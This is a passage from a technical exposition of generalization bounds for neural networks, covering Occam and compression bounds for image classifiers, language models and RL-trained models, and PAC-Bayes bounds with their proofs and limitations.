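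After seeing the data, a user can try ten compression settings and keep the best by adding four bits to the description, enough to identify the chosen setting. Because the bound holds for all models at once, learning rates, restarts and abandoned training runs affect it only if the decoder needs them to rebuild the final model.

### Writing a large network in few bits

At 32 bits per weight, even the last section's network of 24,000 weights takes 768,000 bits to describe. GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, takes about four billion. A useful bound needs descriptions thousands of times shorter, and Lotfi and colleagues got them in 2022 by combining three steps.

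They first restrict training to a low-dimensional subspace. Let D be the number of weights. They draw random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is far smaller than D, and set the network's weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pw.

Training adjusts only the d numbers in w. The decoder can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed fixed in advance, so the description only has to include w. Chunyuan Li and colleagues used this construction in 2018 to measure how many dimensions a task needs, and found that harder tasks need more.

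Quantisation then rounds each number in w to one of a few levels. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient-based training. The usual fix is to round when computing the output but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. This lets training adjust the numbers and the levels together.

Arithmetic coding then stores the sequence of levels, using fewer bits for common levels than for rare ones. If a fraction p_k of the d numbers is at level k, the sequence takes at most about dH + 2 bits, where H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k is the entropy of the levels. The decoder also needs the values of the L levels, at 16 bits each, and their frequencies, at about log₂ d bits each. For d = 5,000, seven levels and an entropy of 2 bits, the total is 10,002 + 7 × (16 + 13) = 10,205 bits, regardless of how many weights the network has.

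A larger d lowers the training error and lengthens the description. The user can try several values and keep the one with the lowest bound. Recording the choice adds a few bits to the description.

### Image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues produced the first error bound better than random guessing for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. They used standard compression tools instead of subspace training. These tools set most weights to zero and round the others to a short list of values, so the description consists of the positions of the nonzero weights, the list, and each nonzero weight's index in the list. Zhou and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, which shortened the effective description but required a bound that applies to distributions over models.

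Lotfi and colleagues set their own 2022 results beside those of Zhou and colleagues. All the figures are upper bounds on the risk, in percent:

| Data set | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90 | 46 | 11.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 90 | 100 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 99 | 100 | 94.6 |
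| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 |

The improvement is large on the easier data sets. On ImageNet, the bound is still far above the held-out error of standard networks from those years, which was roughly 25%.

The 2022 paper also gives much lower figures, such as 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet, by using part of the training data to choose the prior. The paper advises caution about these, because a simple Hoeffding bound for the prior alone, computed on the rest of the data, was as good as or better than earlier bounds of this type. Such bounds therefore come mostly from what amounts to a held-out test.

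The bounds that use no data for the prior are weaker, but they do depend on structure in the data. The bound on CIFAR-10 got worse when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels. It improved when training started from a network already trained on another data set, because the description then had to cover only the changes to that network. Zhou and colleagues proved that if a training procedure overfits, its output cannot be compressed below a certain size. In their experiments on randomised labels, networks that overfitted more needed more bits to describe.

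### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The Occam bound needs a loss with a limited range, but this loss can be arbitrarily large when the model gives the actual next token a probability close to zero.

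Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve this by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and the guess has weight α, the loss stays within an interval of width

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α),

and the margin in the bound is multiplied by Δ. For α = 0.1 the width is about 19 bits. A smaller α changes the model's predictions less but widens the interval, so they choose the α that gives the lowest bound and include it in the description.

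The tokens in a text also depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example. That leaves far fewer examples than tokens, so the description of the model has to be very short. To shorten it, they combine subspace training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. They trained GPT-2 small this way on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about nine billion tokens.

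The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token. The bound on the error rate for predicting the next token exactly was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound on the chance that the right token is missing from the model's top 100 guesses was more informative, at 58.34%. These were the first bounds for language-model pretraining that beat random guessing, but the models they applied to often wrote ungrammatical text.

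Lotfi and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that larger models compress better and get better bounds. Going from 124 million to 849 million weights lowers the bound from 12.12 to 12.01 bits, but the bounds on the exact-token error fluctuate between 95.99% and 96.69%, and the top-100 bound gets slightly worse. They searched the training settings much less thoroughly for the larger models, so the comparison may understate what those models can do.

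#### Counting tokens as data points

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as a data point. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality needs the mean of exp(λ Σ Dᵢ), where Dᵢ is the expected loss on the i-th token minus the actual loss. For independent examples, this mean splits into a product. Tokens are not independent, but we can average over the last one while holding the earlier text fixed. Whatever that text is, the average of the last factor is at most exp(λ²Δ²/8), so we can take it out and repeat the argument for the token before it. The result, Azuma's inequality, has the same form as Hoeffding's.

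The sample size in the bound is now the number of tokens, so the model's description can be much longer without making the bound too loose. Extreme compression even made the bound worse. On GPT-2 small, the earlier method gave a bound of 10.49 bits, and a milder scheme that builds each weight matrix from small blocks gave 7.65. Rounding the weights of the ordinary published GPT-2 small after training gave 7.61.

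The same approach worked for LLaMA2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Lotfi and colleagues took published versions with about two bits per weight and measured their losses on Amber, a data set with 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Upper bound on | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights | 70 billion weights | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, in bits per token | 4.28 | 4.51 | 6.39 | 14.97 |
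| Chance of naming the wrong next token | 47.5% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 99.99% |
| Chance that the right token is outside the top 100 guesses | 12.6% | 14.4% | 25.0% | 99.7% |

The largest model has the worst bound because of its size. At two bits per weight, its 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, which adds about 20 percentage points to the error bound even with 1.2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-weight model's size adds about 6 points.

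These certificates bound the expected loss when the next token is drawn afresh after each context in the data set, averaged over those contexts, rather than the risk defined at the start. A model could satisfy the bound and still do badly on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often highly uncertain, so a model can't do well on a fresh draw just by memorizing the one that occurred. They also estimated the bounded quantity for several sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence, because almost anything that improves with model size would correlate with accuracy across so few models.

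Comparing the bound with those of simpler predictors is more informative. A Markov chain predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last k tokens. Its bound is 10.5 bits for k = 1 but worsens to 22.4 for k = 4, as the table of counts grows. For quantised GPT-2 models restricted to the same context lengths, the bound improves from 11.1 to 7.9 bits, and it reaches 7.6 with the full context. The bound therefore reflects more than the frequencies of short phrases. The limitation to known contexts is less of a problem in antibody design, because biologists start from existing sequences and ask which amino acid to change. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

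### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Many language models are trained further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. The program gives each of the model's answers a reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) derive certificates for such models in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Because a higher reward is better, their certificate is a lower bound on the average reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is the accuracy, which is 1 minus the risk.

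#### Rewards over sampled text

In pretraining, we can compute the loss on each text exactly. Here the reward depends on an answer that the model samples at random, and there are far too many possible answers to compute the average reward exactly. The distribution of answers also differs between models, but the union bound needs one source of randomness shared by all models.

Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the model. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, divides the scores by a temperature, and samples a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its divided score. Adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each divided score and picking the token with the highest total samples from the same distribution. The random numbers do not depend on the model, and once we fix them, the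 answer is a deterministic function of the prompt, the numbers and the model.

Suppose there are m training prompts and n sampled answers to each. The average reward on the samples can differ from the true average reward for two reasons: the m prompts may be unrepresentative, and the n answers to each prompt may be too. Zhu and colleagues give each source of error half of δ, spread over the models by description length, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each. The true average reward is then at least the measured one minus

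Δ(1 + √(1/n)) √((b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

where b is the description length in bits and Δ the range of the reward. With n = 64, the sampling of answers adds only an eighth to the margin from the prompts. To save computation they measure the reward on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts instead of all m, which costs another 2.2 points at δ = 0.05.

The argument also covers multi-turn conversations, as long as the environment is deterministic or its randomness can be separated out in the same way. It does not cover live tools whose behaviour changes over time.

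#### Describing only the update

The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights. Even at two bits per weight, its description would take about eight billion bits, far too many for a useful bound from half a million prompts. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the base model as part of the decoder and describe only what the reinforcement learning changed.

They first train a teacher with ordinary LoRA, which has enough freedom to learn the task well, and then train a student whose update is extremely small. The student generates its own answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The bound depends only on the final model, so the teacher's size adds nothing to it.

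The student's update uses a method called TinyLoRA. For each of 249 weight matrices W, the decoder computes an approximate factorisation UΣVᵀ from the base model. The update to W is then

UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v₁₆P₁₆)Vᵀ,

in which the Pᵢ are random 16 × 16 matrices generated from a fixed seed. Only the 16 numbers v₁ to v₁₆ are trained, so the whole update consists of 249 × 16 = 3,984 numbers. Zhu and colleagues round these to five levels and store them with an arithmetic code that learns the frequencies as it goes. The five levels take another 80 bits. Four more bits record the choice of five levels from ten options.

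They did this for four tasks. The last column follows from their formula at δ = 0.05:

| Task | Training prompts | Description of the update | Gap between measured accuracy and certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries from plain English | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

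Every update fits in less than a kilobyte. The programming and general-knowledge updates are shorter because more than 80% of their numbers are at a single level close to zero.

#### What the certificates guarantee

The certified accuracy was 9 to 51% above the base model's measured accuracy on all four tasks, so the model learned something in training that carries over to new prompts from the same source. The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, with descriptions 14,796 times shorter on average.

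Both the teacher and the tiny update were necessary. When Zhu and colleagues trained the tiny update directly on the rewards, without the teacher, the certificates were 15% lower on average. Ordinary LoRA on the same base model gave only vacuous certificates. With a smaller base model of two billion weights and the smallest ordinary LoRA update, the certificates were below the model's accuracy before training.

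For the database task they also report a lower limit of 0.56 on the reward used in training, which is 1 for a correct query, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed one. The measured reward was 0.64 for the student and 0.04 for the base model. Because the reward has a range of 2, their formula and stated settings would give a gap of about 0.12 between the measured reward and the limit, instead of 0.08, so the limit may be nearer 0.52. Either limit is far above the base model's reward. Part of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, which would also help explain why 8,000 bits are enough.

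The certificates hold only for prompts from the same source as the training prompts. For a different source, Zhu and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to labelled examples from that source. The model is independent of those examples, so the bound does not include the description length and is an ordinary held-out test bound. For nine of the twelve pairs of a training task and a different test task, the certificate was above the base model's accuracy.

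A held-out test was also possible for the original tasks. Each training run used at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64), so most of the hundreds of thousands of prompts were unused. Testing on 4,096 of these would have given a margin of about 2 points, smaller than any of the gaps in the table, and would have worked for the teacher as well.

### Which description language

The Occam bound holds for any description language that we fix in advance. General-purpose programming languages can all simulate one another, so the shortest descriptions of a model in two such languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. Theorists often ignore this constant, but we have to include it when we compute a numerical bound. With 60,000 examples and no training errors, an interpreter of 50,000 bits adds 58 percentage points to the bound.

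Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that simplicity has no absolute meaning, because any set of weights over models becomes a preference for short descriptions in some code. They illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19. Suppose we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit. The first belongs to the class of functions a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, so the union bound gives both the same margin, but the first function gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives f(0) = 9.

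The margin limits how far the risk can exceed the training error, but it does not tell us which class contains a good model. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same is true of the other standard measures. For example, if we reverse the answers of every yes-or-no model in a class on any one set of inputs, the VC dimension of the class does not change. The Occam bound therefore does not prove that simple models are more often right. If a network trained on real photographs has a short description in a code fixed beforehand, that is an empirical fact about the photographs, the network and the code.

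They propose measuring descriptions relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to, including programming languages, software libraries and trained models. They combine this with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts with a mixture of all possible programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Their main theorem limits how much any rival predictor can outperform this method. Up to a constant, the rival's advantage in total loss is at most the information about the data that its code contains and the vantage point lacks. They also prove that no short program can be expected to create such information, so a rival can do much better only if someone supplied it with some of that information.

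The theorem can't serve as a risk certificate, because Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute and the result holds only for the logarithmic loss. Under the zero–one loss, an adversary can construct a sequence on which the method gets every prediction wrong, while a predictor that always gives the same answer is right at least half the time. The paper does give a reason to prefer languages that can refer to existing knowledge with short descriptions. Zhu and colleagues' choice to describe only the update to Qwen3.5-4B fits this well.

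A certificate also requires that the decoder have no access to the training sample. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of *Hamlet*, which takes a long file to write out but only a few words to describe to someone who owns a copy. Similarly, if the decoder had a copy of the training labels, "look up the label in the file" would be a very short description of a model with no training errors. The Occam bound would then certify a risk near zero, although the model would have no basis for predicting the labels of new examples.

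A pretrained model could partly be such a copy. The general-knowledge task of Zhu and colleagues draws on public collections of questions, some of which had been online for years when Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026. If the base model saw those questions and answers during pretraining, the prior was not independent of the sample, and the certificate may be too optimistic. Zhu and colleagues discuss two other limitations, a change in the source of the prompts and the modest size of the model, but not this one. The LLaMA2 bounds of Lotfi and colleagues avoid the problem because their descriptions include all the weights, so it does not matter that Lotfi and colleagues do not know what data Meta trained on.

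### The compressed model and the original

The Occam bound applies to the model that the decoder rebuilds, but people often want to know about a different model, either the original before compression or the one that ordinary training would have produced.

In Lotfi and colleagues' 2023 work on GPT-2, the model trained in compressed form had a validation loss of 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained in the ordinary way. The ordinary model gave the correct token a geometric average of about 70 times as much probability. The upper bound on the loss was 12.12 bits for the compressed model, while the bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits, more than four times the loss of guessing at random. The compressed model's bound shows that some GPT-2 network can learn regularities in text that carry over to new documents, but it gives no limit on how much the ordinary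 network memorised.

Rounding a finished model keeps the two much closer, as with LLaMA2, but the certificate still belongs to the rounded version. For the zero–one loss there is a simple way to extend it. Whenever the original errs on an example, either the compressed model errs too or the two models disagree. Therefore

risk of the original ≤ risk of the compressed model + probability that they disagree.

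The probability that the original and compressed models disagree can be estimated without labels, but the estimate requires fresh inputs because the models may agree more often on the examples that trained both. Suppose the compressed model's risk is certified to be at most 11.6%, as in the 10,000-bit case above, and the two models disagree on 10 of 1,000 fresh inputs. The binomial bound puts the probability of disagreement at no more than 1.7%, so the original model's risk is at most 13.3%. If each of the two bounds fails with probability at most 5%, the combined bound fails with probability at most 10%.

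Without such a check, the certificate does not cover the original model, even if that model has a better training score. The teachers of Zhu and colleagues outscored their students, but some of that lead could come from fitting the particular prompts used in training. Describing a teacher directly would take tens of millions of bits, too many for a useful bound with half a million prompts. The simplest solution is to deploy the certified student and accept the loss of accuracy.

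## PAC-Bayes bounds for distributions over models

The Occam bound contains the term ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior probability of the model h. If a network's weights are real numbers and the prior is spread over a continuum, every single network has probability zero and the term is infinite. Rounding the weights avoids this. Another way is to keep the real-valued weights and bound the risk of choosing at random among many similar networks. The term then depends on how much of the prior the whole group covers. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester developed the first such bounds, called PAC-Bayes bounds, in the late 1990s. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

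### The price of a random model

After seeing the data, the user chooses a posterior Q, a distribution over models. For each new input, the randomised classifier draws a fresh model from Q and predicts with it. Its risk R(Q) is the average risk of models drawn from Q, and its training error r(Q) is their average training error.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior P to Q, which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. For continuous distributions, densities replace the weights. If the 1,000 coin-flippers have equal prior weights, the penalty is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 when Q always picks the winner, ln 100 ≈ 4.6 when Q picks at random among the ten best, and zero when Q picks at random among all 1,000. In the last case, though, the training error is about 50%.

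The theorem compares the two error rates through the same divergence for a pair of coins:

kl(r‖R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)).

This is zero when r = R and grows as they move apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once,

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ K, where K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved a version of this bound in 2001, and Andreas Maurer improved the logarithmic term in 2004. The certificate is the largest R that satisfies the inequality, which a computer finds by trial, as with the binomial tail. If r(Q) = 0, the certificate is 1 − exp(−K). Pinsker's inequality, kl(r‖R) ≥ 2(R − r)², gives a simpler but looser bound, r(Q) + √(K/2).

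### The proof

The proof starts with a change of measure, which turns an average over Q into an average over P. For any function g of the model,

mean of g under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(mean of exp(g) under P).

The mean of exp(g) under P equals the mean under Q of exp(g(h)) P(h)/Q(h). The logarithm of a mean is at least the mean of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the mean of exp(g) under P is at least the mean of g under Q minus KL(Q‖P).

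Next, set g(h) = N kl(r(h)‖R(h)) and bound the mean of exp(g) for one fixed model over random samples. The model makes k errors with probability C(N, k) Rᵏ(1 − R)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, and in that case exp(g) equals (k/N)ᵏ(1 − k/N)ᴺ⁻ᵏ divided by Rᵏ(1 − R)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. The unknown R cancels, so the mean is

Σ C(N, k) (k/N)ᵏ (1 − k/N)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N.

Each of the N + 1 terms is a binomial probability, so the sum is at most N + 1. Maurer showed that the sum is at most 2√N for N ≥ 8. The same bound holds if we also average over models drawn from P, but only because P does not depend on the sample.

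By Markov's inequality, the mean of exp(g) under P exceeds 2√N/δ with probability at most δ over the draw of the sample. Otherwise, the change of measure bounds the mean of N kl(r(h)‖R(h)) under Q by KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ). Because kl is convex, kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most the mean of kl(r(h)‖R(h)) under Q, so dividing by N gives the theorem. The unlikely event does not depend on Q, so the user may choose Q in any way after seeing the data.

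If Q puts all its weight on one model h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), which is the complexity term in the Occam bound. The PAC-Bayes bound adds only ln(2√N) to this, about 6 nats at N = 60,000.

### Gaussian noise on the weights

For a neural network, the usual choice is an independent Gaussian distribution for each weight. If the prior has mean μ₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the posterior has mean μ and standard deviation s, the price of that weight is

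½ (ln(s₀²/s²) + (μ − μ₀)²/s₀² + s²/s₀² − 1),

and the prices of all the weights add up. A weight that keeps its prior distribution costs nothing, so a network can have many idle weights without a worse bound.

Suppose a network has a million weights, the prior has standard deviation s₀ = 0.05, and training moves each weight by 0.005. If the posterior can keep standard deviation s = 0.05 without making errors on the training data, each weight contributes 0.005 nats to the KL divergence, for a total of 5,000. With N = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the certificate is 8.0%. If the posterior must instead use s = 0.005 to avoid training errors, each weight contributes 1.8 nats, the total is 1.8 million, and the certificate is vacuous.

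A region of weights is flat if the training error hardly changes within it. In a flat region the posterior Q can be broad, which helps keep KL(Q‖P) small. The term ln(s₀/s) measures how much more precisely Q fixes a weight than the prior P does, so a broad posterior is like a short description that gives few digits per weight. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used this link to control overfitting in 1993, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied it to flat minima in 1997. KL(Q‖P) can still be large if the flat region is far from the centre of the prior, because of the term (μ − μ₀)²/s₀².

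### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary training ends in such regions. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then placed a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight, and ran another 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the bound itself, with a smooth loss in place of the error count.

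Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random initial weights, which do not depend on the data and are much closer to the trained weights than zero is. They chose the prior's variance from a fixed grid and used a union bound to account for the choice. They could not compute the posterior's average training error exactly, so they bounded it from 150,000 random draws. The resulting risk bounds hold with probability 96.5%.

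| Hidden layers | Weights | KL | Training error of the random network | Its test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 3 × 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 × 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 × 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous |

In the first row K is about 0.094, so the looser formula from Pinsker's inequality would have given 24.5% instead of 16.1%.

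Dziugaite and Roy describe their bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for trained networks with more weights than training examples. Langford and Rich Caruana had used the same approach years earlier on networks with only two hidden units. The certificates are far below the 50% risk of guessing, and increasing the number of weights fivefold raises them by only about six percentage points. But they are five to seven times the test error, and a held-out test set would have certified the same random networks at around 3%. For random labels, a valid certificate must be at least 50%, and the large KL term correctly makes the bound uninformative.

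### Training on the bound

In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, María Pérez-Ortiz and three colleagues trained the posterior on the bound from the start, without an ordinary training run before it. Since the kl inequality has no explicit solution for R, they used formulas that approximate it. The one that usually gave the best certificates on MNIST was

R(Q) ≤ (√(r(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2))²,

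which is tighter than Pinsker's version when the risk is below 25%. They computed the final certificates from the kl inequality. This table shows the best certificate for each setting, again with a failure probability of 3.5%, on the full problems with ten labels:

| Data and network | Centre of the prior | Test error of the random network | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random starting weights | 9.2% | 31.6% |
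| MNIST, convolutional | random starting weights | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected | trained on half the data | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | trained on half the data | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | trained on 70% of the data | 14.8% | 16.7% |

With random starting weights, the KL term dominates training and keeps the posterior close to the prior. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues weakened the term during training, the convolutional network's test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but its certified error bound rose from 21.7% to 28.2%.

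Weakening the KL term too far can also harm accuracy. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, studied a rule that minimises N times the entropy of the training error plus λ times the KL. With λ = 1, the rule corresponds to a form of Bayesian prediction, and in the worst case its risk does not approach the best achievable risk, however much data it gets. If some posterior close to the prior has a risk of 10%, their formula gives a worst-case limit of about 28% with λ = 1. To guarantee convergence, λ has to grow with the sample size, ideally roughly as √N.

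#### Tighter formulas since 2021

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, found better formulas, including R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + K + √(2 r(Q) K). They also showed how to compute the gradient of the kl certificate directly, so training no longer needs an approximation. On MNIST with a random prior centre, the new formula lowered the certificate from 42.5% to 33.5%. After they tuned the weight of the KL term, every formula reached 31.5%, almost the same as the 2021 result of 31.6% for a network of the same size. The new formulas make a good posterior easier to find, but they have not lowered the best certificate on this task.

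On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 73.8% on the error of a four-layer network with about 10,000 weights, compared with 90% error for guessing. They call this the first non-vacuous result of its kind, but Lotfi and colleagues had already reported a bound of 58.2% for compressed networks in 2022, without using data for the prior. Deeper networks still gave vacuous bounds. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the KL term, which grows with the number of weights even when the trained network effectively varies in far fewer directions.

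A different improvement removes ln(2√N) from the price. For a number β > 0 fixed in advance, Catoni replaces kl with the function

C(r, R) = −ln(1 − (1 − e^(−β))R) − βr.

For a fixed model, the mean of exp(N C(r, R)) over samples is exactly 1 under the zero–one loss, so the proof gives C(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/N. With the best β this is the kl bound without the 2√N, but trying several values of β requires a union bound. The saving matters when the KL is small and is negligible when the KL is in the thousands. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares such bounds for language models used as judges in safety oversight. A generalised version of Catoni's bound gave the lowest certificates. Hoeffding-type bounds were about 1.5 percentage points higher on average, and two other bounds about 6.9 points higher.

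### Priors learned from part of the data

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got the low certificates in their table by training the priors on data. The proof only requires the prior to be independent of the examples on which we measure r(Q). We can therefore train the prior on one part of the sample and compute the bound on the other, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) describes. N is then the size of the second part, but we can still train the posterior on all the data.

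Using a larger share of the training data to choose the prior brings it closer to the posterior and lowers the KL, but leaves fewer examples to divide the KL by. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that some learning rules need this split to get a useful bound. In their example, a linear classifier is trained in one pass through 100 examples whose inputs are mostly noise, with steps that shrink during training. The noise in the first few examples has a large effect on the final weights, and no prior fixed in advance can predict it. Even the best such prior, chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution, gives a vacuous bound. A prior that depends on the first 24 examples gives a risk bound of about 15%, computed from the other 76.

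For networks trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, the same method bounded the error at about 11%, compared with 46% in earlier work by Zhou and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues trained the posterior by minimizing the bound. They bounded the error of a 20-layer network at about 23%, and its test error was near 20%. The test error kept falling as they used more of the data to train the prior, up to about 90%.

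Others have tried to learn the prior without setting examples aside. Dziugaite and Roy's *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) lets a differentially private algorithm choose the prior using the whole sample, meaning that no single example can affect the choice much. This makes the bound looser. Their best certificate on MNIST was 21%, for a network with a 12% test error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that Dziugaite and Roy's training algorithm is private only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) also describes localisation, in which the prior favours models with a low training error and a modified theorem accounts for the reuse of the data. Alquier knew of no application of this technique to neural networks.

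#### The objection that this is a held-out test

García-Pérez and colleagues leave data-dependent priors out of their work. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the method amounts to a train–test split with added complexity, because the posterior stays very close to the prior and predicts no better.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the 15-layer network with the best certificate had a test error of 14.9% with the prior's mean weights and 14.8% with the posterior. The prior was trained on 35,000 of the 50,000 training examples. If its mean weights misclassified 15% of the remaining 15,000, the binomial bound would limit their error to about 15.5%, compared with 16.7% for the PAC-Bayes certificate at the same failure probability. The binomial bound would also apply to a network with fixed weights instead of random ones.

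In a few cases the posterior did improve on the prior. For a nine-layer network whose prior was trained on half the data, one training formula lowered the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%. But the certificate for this posterior was 37.3%, whereas a held-out test of the prior's mean would have certified about 26%.

Dziugaite and colleagues concede that someone who only wants a tight risk bound should train on most of any spare data and keep a small part for a held-out test. They use PAC-Bayes bounds because a held-out test can show that a model generalises but not why. A bound that depends on, for example, the distance between the prior and posterior weights can at least identify a property that explains the generalisation.

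### A simple problem with an unlimited price

Any rule that returns a threshold classifier on the whole numbers with no training errors needs fewer than 50 examples for a risk below 25% with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that the PAC-Bayes theorem cannot give such a guarantee. For every learning algorithm, sample size and number B, there is a distribution that some threshold fits perfectly and on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL exceeds B or the risk exceeds 25%. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

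The idea is clearest for algorithms whose output depends only on the order of the examples and their labels. As the input increases, the probability of answering "yes" has to rise from near 0 to near 1, and it can change only at the sampled points. With m examples, it must therefore jump by roughly 1/m or more at one or more of those points. Moving such a point moves the jump, so the possible posteriors have their jumps in many different places. A single prior cannot be close to all of them, and the KL grows with the logarithm of the number of possible places. For other algorithms, Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure, to find a large set of inputs on which the algorithm behaves approximately this way.

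The hard distribution has to depend on the algorithm, because if we know how the inputs are distributed, we can list about 1/ε thresholds that include one with a risk of at most ε. A uniform prior over this list gives a KL term of only about ln(1/ε).

According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that Livni and Moran had used a bound far from the tightest, and that a one-dimensional problem has little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound, the kl form above, can also fail, and that their result extends to any class containing the one-dimensional thresholds, such as linear classifiers with more features.

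The limitation matters little for inputs in a fixed number format. There are about 2⁶⁴ thresholds on 64-bit numbers, so under a uniform prior the KL divergence for a single threshold is 44 nats. With 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the risk bound is 5.0%. The KL divergence still depends on the number format. For a finite range of n numbers, Livni and Moran show only that the required sample must grow at least like log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to get down to 1. For n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ this is 5.

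In the conditional bounds of Grünwald and colleagues' *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021), the prior may depend on a pool that mixes the N training examples with a ghost sample of N more, provided it does not depend on which examples are which. Thresholds can label 2N inputs in at most 2N + 1 ways, so the KL divergence of any posterior from a uniform prior over these labellings is at most ln(2N + 1), or 7.6 nats for N = 1,000. This combines the PAC-Bayes argument with the counting of labellings used in the VC bound.

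### From a random model to a fixed one

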